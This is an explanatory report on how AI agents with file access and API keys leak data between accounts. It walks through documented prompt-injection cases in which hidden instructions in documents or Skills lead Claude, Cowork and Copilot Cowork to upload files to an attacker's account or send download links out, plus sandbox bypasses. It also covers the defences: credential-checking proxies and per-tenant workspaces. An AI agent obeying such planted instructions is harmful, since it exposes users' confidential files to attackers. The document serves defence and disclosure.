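# Security risks of file uploads and API keys for AI agents: leaks between accounts and confirmation before writes

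## What agents can reach through file uploads and API keys

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running code or sending requests to other services. People use agents to sort mail, edit software, file documents and update customer records. Most of this work requires access to someone's data and a credential that other services accept, often an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and an API key is a secret string that identifies an account to the service. An account is the unit to which the service assigns data and permissions, and it can represent one person or a company of thousands.

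Cross-account leakage happens when one account can read another account's data without permission. Ordinary software can leak this way too, but agents make the problem harder because they decide which requests to send partly based on text that strangers wrote, and the service receiving them often checks little beyond the API key.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a bookkeeper types, "Upload the March invoice from our paper supplier and tell me the total." The application sends her sentence to the model with a list of tools, including each tool's name, description and schema, which is a formal statement of the values the tool takes. The model picks a tool and returns a structured request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the request's fields: an identifier, the tool's name, and an input object that holds the arguments.

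At this point nothing has happened to the invoice, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The application reads the request, opens the invoice and sends it with the API key over the network to a storage service. The service looks up the key, finds the account it belongs to, checks that the account may upload files, and stores the file. The application then passes the service's reply to the model as the result of the call. The model may then request another call (here, one that reads the text of the invoice), and the application repeats the process until the model gives a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps, using a weather lookup as its example.

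The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the application supplies the key. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. For example, if the application knows which order a customer wants refunded, the refund tool should take no order number as an argument, and ordinary code should fill it in. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because text that the model reads cannot change a value that the model never writes.

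Some tools, including web search and code execution, are exceptions to this division of labour because Anthropic runs them on its own machines. The developer's application usually receives these calls only after they have finished, so it cannot add a confirmation step, in which a person approves a call before it runs. The argument of a code execution call is a whole program. If the environment allows network access, that program can send its own requests using any key included in its code.

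A model can also see a key because a user pastes it into a chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the key may then be copied into the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. The paper recommends that the model only name a connection, while a component the model cannot access adds the key. In the researchers' test, a request to GitHub, the code-hosting service, succeeded although the code that sent it contained no key. The researchers work for Corvic AI and tested its product with sixteen probes, which is thin evidence for the product. Their main caveat is that an agent that holds no key can still carry out an operation that is authorised and harmful. This caveat does not depend on the test, and it runs against the company's commercial interest.

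### What an API key proves

An API key is a bearer credential, so whoever presents it acts as the account. Each request carries the key in a header, and the service records the usage under the relevant organisation and project, as OpenAI's *API Overview* describes. According to Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys*, Google's keys identify the project making a call, not the person using the application, and Google rules them out for "secure authorization". These keys do not expire, so a thief can use a stolen one until the owner revokes or regenerates it.

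Anthropic's *Authentication* describes newer API keys that act as a specific identity. A personal key acts as the user who owns it, and a service account key acts as an identity that an administrator created for a program. An older type acts as "no one" and belongs to a workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account with its own keys and files. The difference matters a good deal when an employee leaves, because their personal key stops working and the workspace key does not. It is less help in identifying who made a request, because colleagues who share a personal key all reach the service as its owner.

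The bookkeeper's application might fetch the same invoice three times: once because she asks for it, once because a colleague using the same installation asks for it, and once because the agent follows an instruction buried in a supplier's PDF. The application attaches the same key each time, so the storage service can't tell the requests apart. The key proves which account is acting, but not who asked or why, and the service can't get that information unless the developer has built another way to send it.

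### What an upload endpoint does

An upload endpoint is the address where a service accepts files. It stores the uploaded bytes under the account whose API key came with the request and returns a file ID, which later requests use to refer to the file. The example request in Anthropic's *Files API* contains only the key, a version date for the API, and the file. The reply contains the file's ID, name, type, size, and creation time.

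The upload request has no field for a recipient, because the API key determines which account receives the file. Some of Anthropic's keys cover several workspaces, and a request with one of those must also name the workspace, but Anthropic accepts only workspaces that the key's owner can already reach. If the header contains another customer's key, the same file from the same computer goes into that customer's storage, and the service reports success either way.

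Anthropic accepts files of up to 500 MB, and OpenAI accepts up to 512 MB per file and 2.5 TB per project, so many small firms could send their entire customer list in one request. Anthropic keeps a file until someone deletes it or it expires, and the uploader may set the expiry at anywhere from an hour to 90 days. Anthropic does not let anyone download an uploaded file, but this is a weak safeguard because any holder of a key with access to the same workspace can later give the file to a model and ask what it contains.

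### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a document, web page or message that an agent reads and then follows as if its user had given them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a user who asks for a summary of a web page on which someone has written that the user wants private data emailed to a certain address. Willison writes that there is a very good chance the model will send the data.

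Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", traces the weakness to how models take in text. The user's request and the contents of the page enter the model as one sequence of tokens, the units of text it processes, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by their source. He named the attack after SQL injection, an older technique that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The user is the victim of prompt injection, whereas in jailbreaking the user tries to talk a model out of its own rules. Results also vary from run to run, so an attack that fails ten times in a developer's tests may still succeed later.

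The confused deputy is a much older idea and involves no language model. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority leads into using it on their behalf. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

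Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler "serving two masters", because it held one authority from the user and another from the operators and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. With capabilities, a user who wants output written to a file has to pass along her own right to write there, because the file's name alone is not enough.

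An agent with an API key is in much the same position as that compiler, a comparison that Kenney and colleagues also draw. It receives the user's instructions and a stranger's text in one stream, and the key works equally well for actions prompted by either. Prompt injection is one way to misdirect a confused deputy, but a deputy can also go wrong without it. For example, a server that holds an administrator's key is a confused deputy if it returns the record for any number a customer types in, without checking whose record it is. A filter for malicious instructions would not prevent this, because the request contains none.

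### Why an upload is both a read and a write

Rules for agents commonly distinguish reads, which bring data to the agent, from writes, which change or send something outside the agent's own working area. An upload does both, since it reads a local file and writes a copy elsewhere. It can easily be mistaken for a harmless action because it leaves the original file intact. A rule that restricts only deletion and editing would allow uploads, even though they pose a greater risk to confidentiality than either.

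Some actions that look like reads also write data. Fetching a web page or loading an image sends an address to a server, and that address can contain data. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a case from January 2026 involving the email assistant Superhuman AI. Instructions in one email led the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form through a request to load an image. The assistant had permission to load images from Google's documents domain, which also hosts Google Forms, and Forms saves data that arrives in such a request. Superhuman fixed the fault.

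### Three paths between accounts

Data can cross from one account to another by these routes:

- Outward: an attacker gets an agent to send data from its user's account to an account or address that the attacker controls.
- Sideways: several users work through one key or one file store, and the agent of one user reads what another user put there.
- Through a server: a program that connects agents to other services on behalf of many customers uses the wrong customer's credential or returns the wrong customer's data.

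An agent can leak data to an attacker when it has what Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The bookkeeper's agent has all three, even though nobody has been careless. It can open the firm's invoices, it reads PDFs that outsiders wrote, and it has an upload tool. Limiting the tool to a single reputable service does not necessarily prevent the leak, because the attacker can have an account there too. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* demonstrated this with Anthropic's upload endpoint and the attacker's own API key.

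Willison's collection suggests that the combination is common. His 2025 essay names more than a dozen affected products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and new cases were still appearing in July 2026. That month, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer through Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which Anthropic had designed to guard against this kind of theft. Anthropic has since closed the gap. Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, so they provide little evidence of how often criminals exploit the weakness. Vendors have usually responded by blocking the specific route through which data could leave. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three conditions to remove.

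Willison also holds that removing one of the three capabilities is the only reliable defence. The Economist argued in September 2025 that builders of AI systems should instead think like Victorian engineers, who built in redundancy because they could not trust their iron. Willison answers that in security a defence that works 99% of the time has failed, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. His argument is stronger for the outward path, because an attacker can search for weak points and easily send another email after a failed attempt, whereas a bridge built with poor iron faces no such adversary. Filters leave the path open, but they lower the odds of a successful attack and are still worth having where an agent needs all three capabilities.

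Files can also leak between customers without an attacker. If two customers' files are stored under one API key, the service treats them all as belonging to a single account and will return any of them on request. One customer's file can then reach the other because a bug swaps two file IDs, or because an agent lists the available files and opens the one with the likeliest name. Defences against prompt injection don't prevent this, since the agent need not have read any hostile text or contacted any outside address.

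## How an agent can be made to upload files to an attacker's account

In the best-documented case of data leaking from one account to another, the data passes through Anthropic's own upload endpoint. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. The company had recently allowed code that Claude writes during a chat to send network requests. That code runs in a sandbox, which isolates it from other systems, and may contact only the network destinations on an egress allowlist.

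Anthropic called the default setting "Package managers only". Package managers are services that supply ready-made software, and Claude needs them to install whatever a task requires. The list of permitted domains was short, but its first entry was api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, where anyone, including an attacker, can open an account.

### From a document to the attacker's account

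In Rehberger's demonstration, the victim asks Claude to summarise a document that came from the attacker. Instructions in the document lead Claude to use its feature for searching past chats to find the victim's most recent conversation, then save the text as a file in the sandbox. Claude then runs a short program that uploads the file to Anthropic using an API key that the attacker supplied, so the file goes into the attacker's storage. The attacker can then see it in Anthropic's console.

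Embrace The Red reports a limit of 30 MB per upload, while Anthropic states 500 MB. The difference matters little in practice because the attacker can have the agent send several files.

The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt. Claude then refused the instructions for some time, partly because it treated the API key in them as suspicious, before he got the attack working again. Such refusals mean an attack takes more work to develop, but an attacker can test it on Claude themselves before sending anything to a victim.

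Anthropic closed Rehberger's ticket within an hour, telling him that the issue was out of scope for its disclosure programme because it concerned model safety. Rehberger replied that it was a security vulnerability caused by the default network settings, and then published his findings. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that this kind of data theft was in scope and attributed the closure to a process error. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* gives the same sequence of events.

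The classification affects who fixes the problem and how. If the fault lies in the model, the natural response is to train Claude to refuse more often. Engineers can fix a fault in the network settings by changing what the sandbox can send, regardless of what the model does. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

### The same attack in Cowork

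Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 without closing this gap. Cowork is an agent for office work that reads, edits and creates files in a folder the user gives it access to. Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor published a demonstration of the same attack on Cowork.

The victim in PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* connects Cowork to a folder of confidential real estate files, uploads a document that appears to be a Skill (a set of reusable instructions for Claude), and asks Cowork to analyse the folder with it. The document contains hidden instructions to send the largest available file to Anthropic's upload endpoint using the attacker's API key. In the demonstration, Cowork sent a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, and never asked for approval.

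PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. It also tested Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, in a separate scenario where a user building an AI tool uploads a malicious integration guide. Opus 4.5 sent customer records to the attacker's account, so choosing the stronger model was not enough to prevent the attack. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts it made with either model, so this one success doesn't establish the conclusion in The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* that Opus 4.5 "remains highly vulnerable".

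Cowork also puts more data at risk than the one conversation taken in Rehberger's demonstration. It can have access to a folder of business documents and connect to the user's browser and to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and data to agents through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each connection can bring in more private data and more text from strangers, two of the three ingredients of Willison's trifecta.

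Reports differ on where the flaw began. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces it to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Rehberger and PromptArmor both describe it as a flaw in code execution in the Claude chat application. The difference matters for determining which products Anthropic has fixed.

### How the attacker reads a file that cannot be downloaded

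Anthropic marks uploaded files as not downloadable, but the attacker can put a file's ID in a message to Claude and ask about the contents. PromptArmor's demonstration ended with the attacker asking Claude about the loan estimate in this way.

The security company Check Point found that the restriction does not even stop a determined key holder from getting the original file. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) obtained a downloadable copy identical to a file they had uploaded, and they describe the restriction as an architectural choice rather than a security boundary. They reason that blocking downloads has little point because anyone who can upload a file to a workspace usually has access to the original already, but that assumption fails when the uploader is an agent working for someone else.

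### Why every check passed

The security checks all worked as designed in these attacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an account by the company's engineers, says of the attack on Cowork, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Claude's code in Cowork could read only the files that the user had shared. The egress check compared the upload's destination with the allowlist, found api.anthropic.com and let the request through. Anthropic could not simply delete that entry, because Cowork needs the company's API to work.

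The API received a valid key for a real account and a request to store a file in that account, which is the same kind of request that thousands of legitimate programs send. It had no record that the contents belonged to another customer, because the loan estimate had come from a folder on the victim's computer.

Nobody had stolen a credential either. Anthropic keeps the Cowork user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. This protects well against key theft, but not against an attacker who supplies their own key. Replacing the victim's keys afterwards would achieve nothing, and the victim's usage records would be little help because the upload appears only in the attacker's records.

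The case also shows a limit of Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, in which whoever requests a write must supply their own authority to make it. The attacker did supply it, in the form of a key that allowed writing to the attacker's storage. Claude misused the victim's permission to read the folder. A check on who may write to the destination will approve such an upload every time, because it doesn't test whether this user's data may go to that account.

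### Can users be expected to notice?

Before Anthropic changed the network controls, it relied partly on users to notice an attack. The documentation that Rehberger quotes recommends monitoring Claude and stopping it if it uses or accesses data unexpectedly. For Cowork, Anthropic's help page offered four tips, which Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, quotes in full:

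- Avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive local files, such as financial documents.
- Limit Claude's browser extension to trusted sites.
- Extend Claude's default internet access only to trusted sites.
- Monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection.

Following the first tip would have kept the loan estimate safe, but the victim could not then have used Cowork for the work they wanted done. PromptArmor notes that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where sensitive files tend to accumulate. The tips about trusted sites would not have helped, because the upload went to Anthropic itself.

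Willison thinks the last tip is unfair because it tells people who are not programmers to watch for signs of prompt injection. PromptArmor's demonstration supports his objection. Cowork displayed the upload as a running command, which the user could expand to read the request. But before the request finished, the user would have had to understand the command, realise that the task did not call for an upload, and recognise that the API key was not theirs.

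The warning has some value, because a person who notices odd behaviour early in a long task may be able to stop the agent before it does more damage, and users choose which folders to share. Willison credits Anthropic with being honest about the risk, since the company cannot guarantee that its filters will catch every future attack, but he objects to advice that relies on ordinary users to spot attacks. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace makes a similar point in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026). She says that people with technical knowledge can isolate agents and avoid risky connections, but that most of the people Cowork is meant for lack that knowledge.

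Users can miss malicious instructions even in a technical setting, as Anthropic found in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a routine request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Unlike in the Cowork case, the instructions came through the user rather than a document Claude had opened. The result still casts doubt on the idea that users will spot a bad instruction, since here the user supplied it.

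Anthropic has since accepted much of Willison's argument. Its engineers write that a non-technical worker should not be expected to judge shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). They want administrators to set an always-on boundary where approving an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks.

### Anthropic's fix

Anthropic described its fix on 25 May 2026. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system inside the user's real one. Anthropic added a proxy to that machine, a program that intercepts requests on their way to Anthropic's API. The process now works as follows:

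1. The virtual machine receives a session token, a credential for that session with narrower permissions than the user's own.
2. Code in the virtual machine sends a request to api.anthropic.com, and the proxy intercepts it.
3. The proxy inspects the credential in the request as well as the destination.
4. If the credential is the virtual machine's own session token, the proxy passes the request on. If it is any other key, including one that an attacker put in a document, the proxy rejects the request.

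The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data. Without this block, a request with an acceptable credential could still make a server contact another address.

With this fix, a malicious document may still cause Claude to attempt the upload. The attempt fails because the attacker's key does not match the session token, so stopping the attack no longer depends on Claude recognising it. The fix closely resembles Rehberger's October proposal, except that it ties requests to one session of the user's account.

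Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers could not make the same check. Developers send requests to the API from many different computers with many different keys, and Cowork's requests look the same as theirs. If a loan estimate arrives with the attacker's key, the server has no way to distinguish an attacker uploading their own file from somebody else's agent uploading it for them. The check is possible in the virtual machine because the session that sent the request and the token it should use are both known there.

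Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine's operating system. The new proxy is presumably not one of them, because it runs inside that machine. Anthropic's engineers also warn that custom software is often the weakest part of a system. In this case, the allowlist proxy they had written failed, while the standard isolation software held. The new proxy checks the right thing, but it is also custom software.

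### When the fix shipped and what it covers

Anthropic's account doesn't include a release date for the fix. Apostol reported on 16 January 2026 that the company planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and the way it interacts with the API, so the update had not shipped by then. By 25 May, Anthropic was describing the update in the past tense. On this evidence, it was released between those two dates, at least 83 days after Rehberger's report.

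It is less clear whether the fix reached claude.ai, the product in which Rehberger found the problem. Code execution there runs in temporary containers on Anthropic's own infrastructure, not in Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic describes the new proxy only for Cowork. InfoQ's later summary, *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, also attributes the change only to Cowork.

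Anthropic may well have made a similar change to claude.ai, where it would arguably be easier because the company controls the computers that send the requests. There is some evidence of such a check in a third product, Anthropic's agent for Slack. *Inside Claude Tag for Slack* (derivai) reports that a proxy decrypts the agent's requests to api.anthropic.com and checks them against a policy. This is one person's observation of a different product, so it doesn't establish whether claude.ai has the same check.

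Administrators who need certainty can turn off network access for code execution, as PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026) recommends in its strictest configuration. Claude can then no longer install software packages, which some kinds of data analysis need.

### An allowed domain grants every function behind it

Anthropic put api.anthropic.com on its allowlist because Cowork needed to call the model, but this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic now describes each entry on the list as a "capability grant", meaning that permission to contact a domain includes permission to use every function the agent can reach there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations.

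Other services have the same property. Rehberger suspected that further domains on the default list would permit similar attacks, and PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) explains how they might. Agents install code from npm, a registry of software packages, and download it from GitHub, but anyone with a free account can also publish to either one. PromptArmor's general rule is that an attacker can extract data through any service that accepts authenticated writes, if the attacker can supply the credentials. The guide bases this on how the services work and reports no test of an attack through npm or GitHub, but the Files API case follows the same pattern, which makes the warning more credible.

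Broad allowlist entries add to the problem. A company that wants its agent to reach one storage area on Amazon's cloud may allow every address under amazonaws.com to save time. An attacker can rent storage under the same domain, and the allowlist will accept it. PromptArmor recommends listing the exact address instead.

Willison has collected two cases in which the allowlist itself included an unsafe domain. In November 2025, PromptArmor showed that the default allowlist of Google's programming tool Antigravity included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. An attacker doesn't need an API key to collect data this way. Two months earlier, Noma Security had examined Agentforce, an agent product from the business software company Salesforce. Salesforce let the interface load images only from listed domains, but one of those domains had expired. The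 researchers registered it and received data about sales leads on their own server. Salesforce corrected the list and added new controls on outbound links.

The Agentforce entry may have been sensible when someone added it, so an allowlist needs periodic review as well as careful selection. Neither measure would have solved Anthropic's problem, because the company owned api.anthropic.com, had listed its exact address and could not do without it. In such a case, the control has to check the credential or the requested operation as well as the domain.

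Companies can apply some controls of this kind on their own networks. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* recommends that Enterprise customers use a proxy to add a header naming the Anthropic organisations their traffic may reach. The stated purpose is to stop employees from using personal accounts to evade company controls. A company that also wants to block uploads made with an outsider's API key should test whether this works before relying on the header.

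PromptArmor's middle-tier configuration for Cowork still permits package managers, including the kind of service that its allowlist guide warns about. This is reasonable for a team whose agent must install software. For a team that only wants to search and summarise confidential documents, the extra access adds risk without much benefit.

### When a link carries the access

An attacker does not always need to supply an API key. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an attack on Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft 365 agent that works with its user's permissions. The attack uses pre-authenticated download links for files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in.

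A user uploads a Skill that contains malicious instructions and asks Copilot Cowork to review the week's work. The agent gets download links for the user's files and sends the user a Teams message with external images whose addresses contain those links. When the user opens the message, Teams requests the images from the attacker's server, which receives the links as part of the requests. The attacker can then download the files directly from Microsoft.

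Microsoft's documentation said that Copilot Cowork asks permission before sending an email or a Teams message. PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this. This exception is risky even though the user already has access to the information, because opening a message can cause the user's software to contact an outside server.

A proxy that rejects unfamiliar API keys would not stop this attack, because no request contains one. Limits on upload size would not help either, since the agent passes on only a short link and the file never has to go through the agent's sandbox.

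The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Five trials of one set of instructions cannot establish a general success rate, but they suggest this attack was dependable. Copilot Cowork initially chose between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 automatically. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two, the same instructions worked and exposed more files because the model searched more thoroughly for the user's recent documents.

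Administrators can prevent the agent from obtaining these links by blocking downloads from a SharePoint site or for files with a particular sensitivity label. Users can then view those files only in a browser, and cannot download, print or synchronise them, or open them in applications such as Word and Excel. Many offices would find that too restrictive for everyday documents, though it may be acceptable for a small set of highly confidential ones. PromptArmor also recommends reducing unnecessary permissions across Microsoft 365, which limits what a misdirected agent can find.

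PromptArmor later found another way out of the same product's sandbox. Its *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a trusted file-syncing service outside the sandbox that would contact any web address it received. Code inside the sandbox could therefore use the service to reach an attacker's server. PromptArmor reported this on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw.

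## How users who share a key or a file store can reach each other's data

An application that uses one API key for all its customers can leak one customer's files to another even without an attacker, because the AI provider sees a single account. If a company sells a document assistant to 400 firms this way, only the company's code tracks which firm each file came from, and the provider can't catch mistakes in that code.

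### What Anthropic separates and what it leaves to the developer

A file stored with Anthropic belongs to the workspace that received it, not to an end user, a conversation or a session. Anyone who holds an API key with access to that workspace can list its files, ask Claude about their contents and delete them. The same boundary applies to Skills and to batches of messages sent for later processing, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*.

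According to Anthropic's *Files*, a listing gives the same details for each file as the reply to an upload, including its ID and name. None of these details identifies the end user. Files from Anthropic's hosted agent service can also carry a session ID, which a developer can use to list only one session's files. This filter helps developers find files but doesn't protect them, because a caller who omits it gets the list for the whole workspace.

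Every organisation also has a Default Workspace, which it cannot delete and which is open to more people than its other workspaces. It has no member list, and every service account and every user whose role in the organisation allows API access can use it. A developer might test a product there with the first few customers' files and later create a separate workspace for each customer. Colleagues and programs that have nothing to do with those customers can still read the original files unless the developer deletes them.

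A user with the Workspace Limited Developer role cannot download or delete files on the Files page of Anthropic's web console. Anthropic applies that limit only in the console, and the same user can create an API key and send requests directly.

### File IDs that come from users

Anthropic tells developers never to accept file IDs from end users or other untrusted sources, because one user could then read what another uploaded.

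This mistake is much older than AI agents. Security specialists call it an insecure direct object reference. An application takes a record's identifier from the user and fetches the record without checking whether that user may see it. For example, a customer looking at invoice 1041 on a shop's website changes the number in the address to 1042 and gets a stranger's invoice. The shop's program, another confused deputy, checked that the customer had logged in but not whose invoice it was.

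An application that accepts file IDs from its users makes the same mistake as the shop. Anthropic checks only the application's key on each request, and that key gives access to every file in the workspace, so the check doesn't stop a user from submitting the ID of another user's file.

Anthropic's file IDs are long strings of letters and digits rather than sequential numbers, so they are hard to guess, but they aren't secret. They appear in every file listing and in the response that reports a file Claude has generated, and an application may copy either into a log or a web page. According to Google's *Using files*, developers can choose a file's ID, using up to 40 lowercase letters, digits and dashes. An ID that combines a client's name with the tax year would be easy to guess.

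Agents make the old flaw harder to guard against. In a conventional web application, IDs arrive through a few known places, such as the page address or a form. With an agent, a user can type an ID into the chat, or a document can contain one, and the model may copy it into a tool call's arguments. The ID then looks like any other argument the model wrote, so the application has to check it just before running the call. It is safer still to keep file IDs away from the model and have ordinary code fill them in.

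### An accounting firm with three clients

An accounting firm gives clients A, B and C an agent that answers questions about their accounts. The clients log in to the firm's website and upload documents, which the application stores through Anthropic's Files API using one key and one workspace. A has uploaded its payroll, B a tax return and C a year of bank statements. The agent has one tool for listing files and another for reading them.

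Client A asks, "Which of my documents do you have?" The agent calls the listing tool, and the application sends the request with the firm's key. Anthropic returns the 20 newest files in the workspace, or up to 1,000 if the application asks for more, including files that belong to clients B and C. If the agent repeats the list, A learns the names of the other clients' documents without doing anything improper. A name such as "redundancy plan, draft 3" reveals a good deal even if nobody opens the file. The agent may also open another client's document because its name seems to fit A's next question.

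If A gets hold of the ID of B's tax return, perhaps from an error message, A can include it in a question. The application passes the ID on, Anthropic finds the file in the workspace, and Claude summarises the return for A. Each ID exposes the contents of only one file.

Client C uploads a PDF from one of its suppliers. The PDF contains hidden instructions to list every file and include figures from each in the answer. If the agent complies, C sees A's and B's private data in the chat. The supplier gets nothing unless the agent can also send data out. If it can, for example by uploading files with a key the attacker supplied, one document from one client's supplier could expose the files of all three clients. C could also type the same instructions into the chat, where a filter that scans only documents would miss them.

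The firm's first possible remedy is a table in its own database, with a row for each file that gives the file ID and the client it belongs to. Anthropic advises developers to keep a record of this kind. The application knows from the login which client is asking, and it consults the table before every call:

- For a listing, it returns the rows that belong to A and sends no listing request to Anthropic.
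- For B's tax return, it looks for a row that matches both A and the file ID, finds none, and refuses.
- For the instructions in C's PDF, it refuses any file that isn't C's. The model cannot change this, because the client's identity comes from the login and not from anything the model writes.

The table works only if every tool and program that accesses the files checks it, including those that read files, delete them or prepare summaries overnight. If a programmer leaves the check out of one of them, Anthropic will still carry out the request, because the firm's key covers all three clients. The table also doesn't restrict code that uses the key directly, such as a program the agent writes and runs in an environment where the key is available.

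For applications that hold data for several customers, or tenants, Anthropic recommends the stronger arrangement of giving each tenant its own workspace. The accounting firm would create three workspaces, each with a key that works only in that workspace. Listing files with A's key then returns only A's files. Requesting B's tax return with A's key gives the same "not found" error as requesting a file that doesn't exist, so A can't confirm that the return is there. The PDF can still mislead the agent, but the agent can reach only C's files. These protections hold even if the firm's own code doesn't check who owns a file.

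| Event | One key and one workspace | Table of clients and files | One workspace per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks for a list of files | Names of all three clients' files | A's file names | A's file names |
| A supplies the ID of B's tax return | Contents of the return | Nothing, if the tool checks the table | Nothing |
| The agent follows instructions in C's PDF | Files of all three clients | C's files, if every tool checks the table | C's files |

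Separate workspaces still require careful programming, because the firm's application holds all three keys. If a bug made it select B's key while A was logged in, A would have access to everything B has stored. However, the application can choose the key in one place, right after login, which is easier to test than a check in every tool.

The risk also depends on the type of key. If the firm used an Anthropic key that covers several workspaces, only the workspace named in each request would separate its clients' data.

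A workspace per client also doesn't separate the people who work for that client. A's receptionist could ask the agent about A's payroll as easily as A's director could. If that matters, the firm needs the table as well, with a row for each person or role. The workspace still limits the damage when someone makes a mistake in the table.

A firm that buys Claude through a cloud provider should check whether workspaces restrict access to data. On Anthropic's AWS platform, an access policy can apply to a single workspace. On Google Cloud, a role applies to every workspace in the project, and Anthropic warns that workspaces in one project do not limit who can read their contents. The accounting firm would presumably need a separate Google Cloud project for each client.

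The accounting firm is hypothetical. Anthropic's documentation supports the description of what the firm's key can access, but doesn't show how often real applications leak data between customers this way.

### What a service with thousands of tenants can do

For much of 2026, Anthropic allowed each organisation 100 workspaces. It has since raised the default to 1,000, and organisations that need more can ask their account team. Archived workspaces don't count towards the limit, so archiving a departed tenant's workspace makes room for another. Developers can create workspaces through Anthropic's administrative API, so they can set one up automatically whenever a customer signs up.

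The old limit would have ruled out this design for many small software companies. The new one is enough for most of them, but not for a service with 5,000 tenants. If that service spread its tenants evenly over 1,000 workspaces, five would share each one. A mistake could then expose a tenant's files to four others instead of 4,999, though the application would still need a table to keep the five tenants' files separate. The service could also give its most sensitive tenants a workspace each and group the rest.

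Developers should also decide what their sign-up code does at the workspace limit, when Anthropic returns an error instead of creating another workspace. If the code responds by putting the new customer in the Default Workspace, the customer's files end up where the most people can read them. Storage may run out before workspaces do, because Anthropic allows 1 TB for the whole organisation. With 1,000 tenants, that averages 1 GB each, or two files of the maximum size.

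An application can also leave less in the shared store by keeping documents in its own storage and including their text in the request when a client asks about them. There is then no file at Anthropic for another client to find. The application has to send the text again each time and must still control access to its own storage, but it can divide that storage to suit its customers and isn't bound by Anthropic's limit.

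After a file reaches its expiry date, Claude can no longer read it, but Anthropic keeps its metadata readable for up to 30 days. The file still appears in listings during that time, so client A could see the name of B's redundancy plan. Deleting the file removes the metadata immediately.

### OpenAI and Google use projects

According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, files, storage, assistants and threads (saved conversations) belong to a project, and only its members and administrators can reach them. An organisation can create 2,000 projects by default, twice the number of workspaces Anthropic allows. Threads follow the same rule as files, so a thread ID from a user needs the same check as a file ID. Without that check, one customer could open another's conversation.

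Owners can restrict an OpenAI key to reading or to particular endpoints. This helps prevent unwanted changes, but it doesn't separate tenants. The restriction applies to kinds of operation, not individual customers' files, so a read-only key can still read every customer's documents in the project. OpenAI's service account keys can read and write everything in their project by default, so a developer who wants less access has to change the setting.

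A vector store holds documents cut into short passages and lets a program search for the passages closest in meaning to a question. If several clients share a store, a search draws on everyone's files unless it filters by client. OpenAI lets developers attach up to 16 attributes to each file, and one of these could record the client's name for use in the filter. Giving each client a separate vector store avoids depending on the filter, although the application still has to select the right store.

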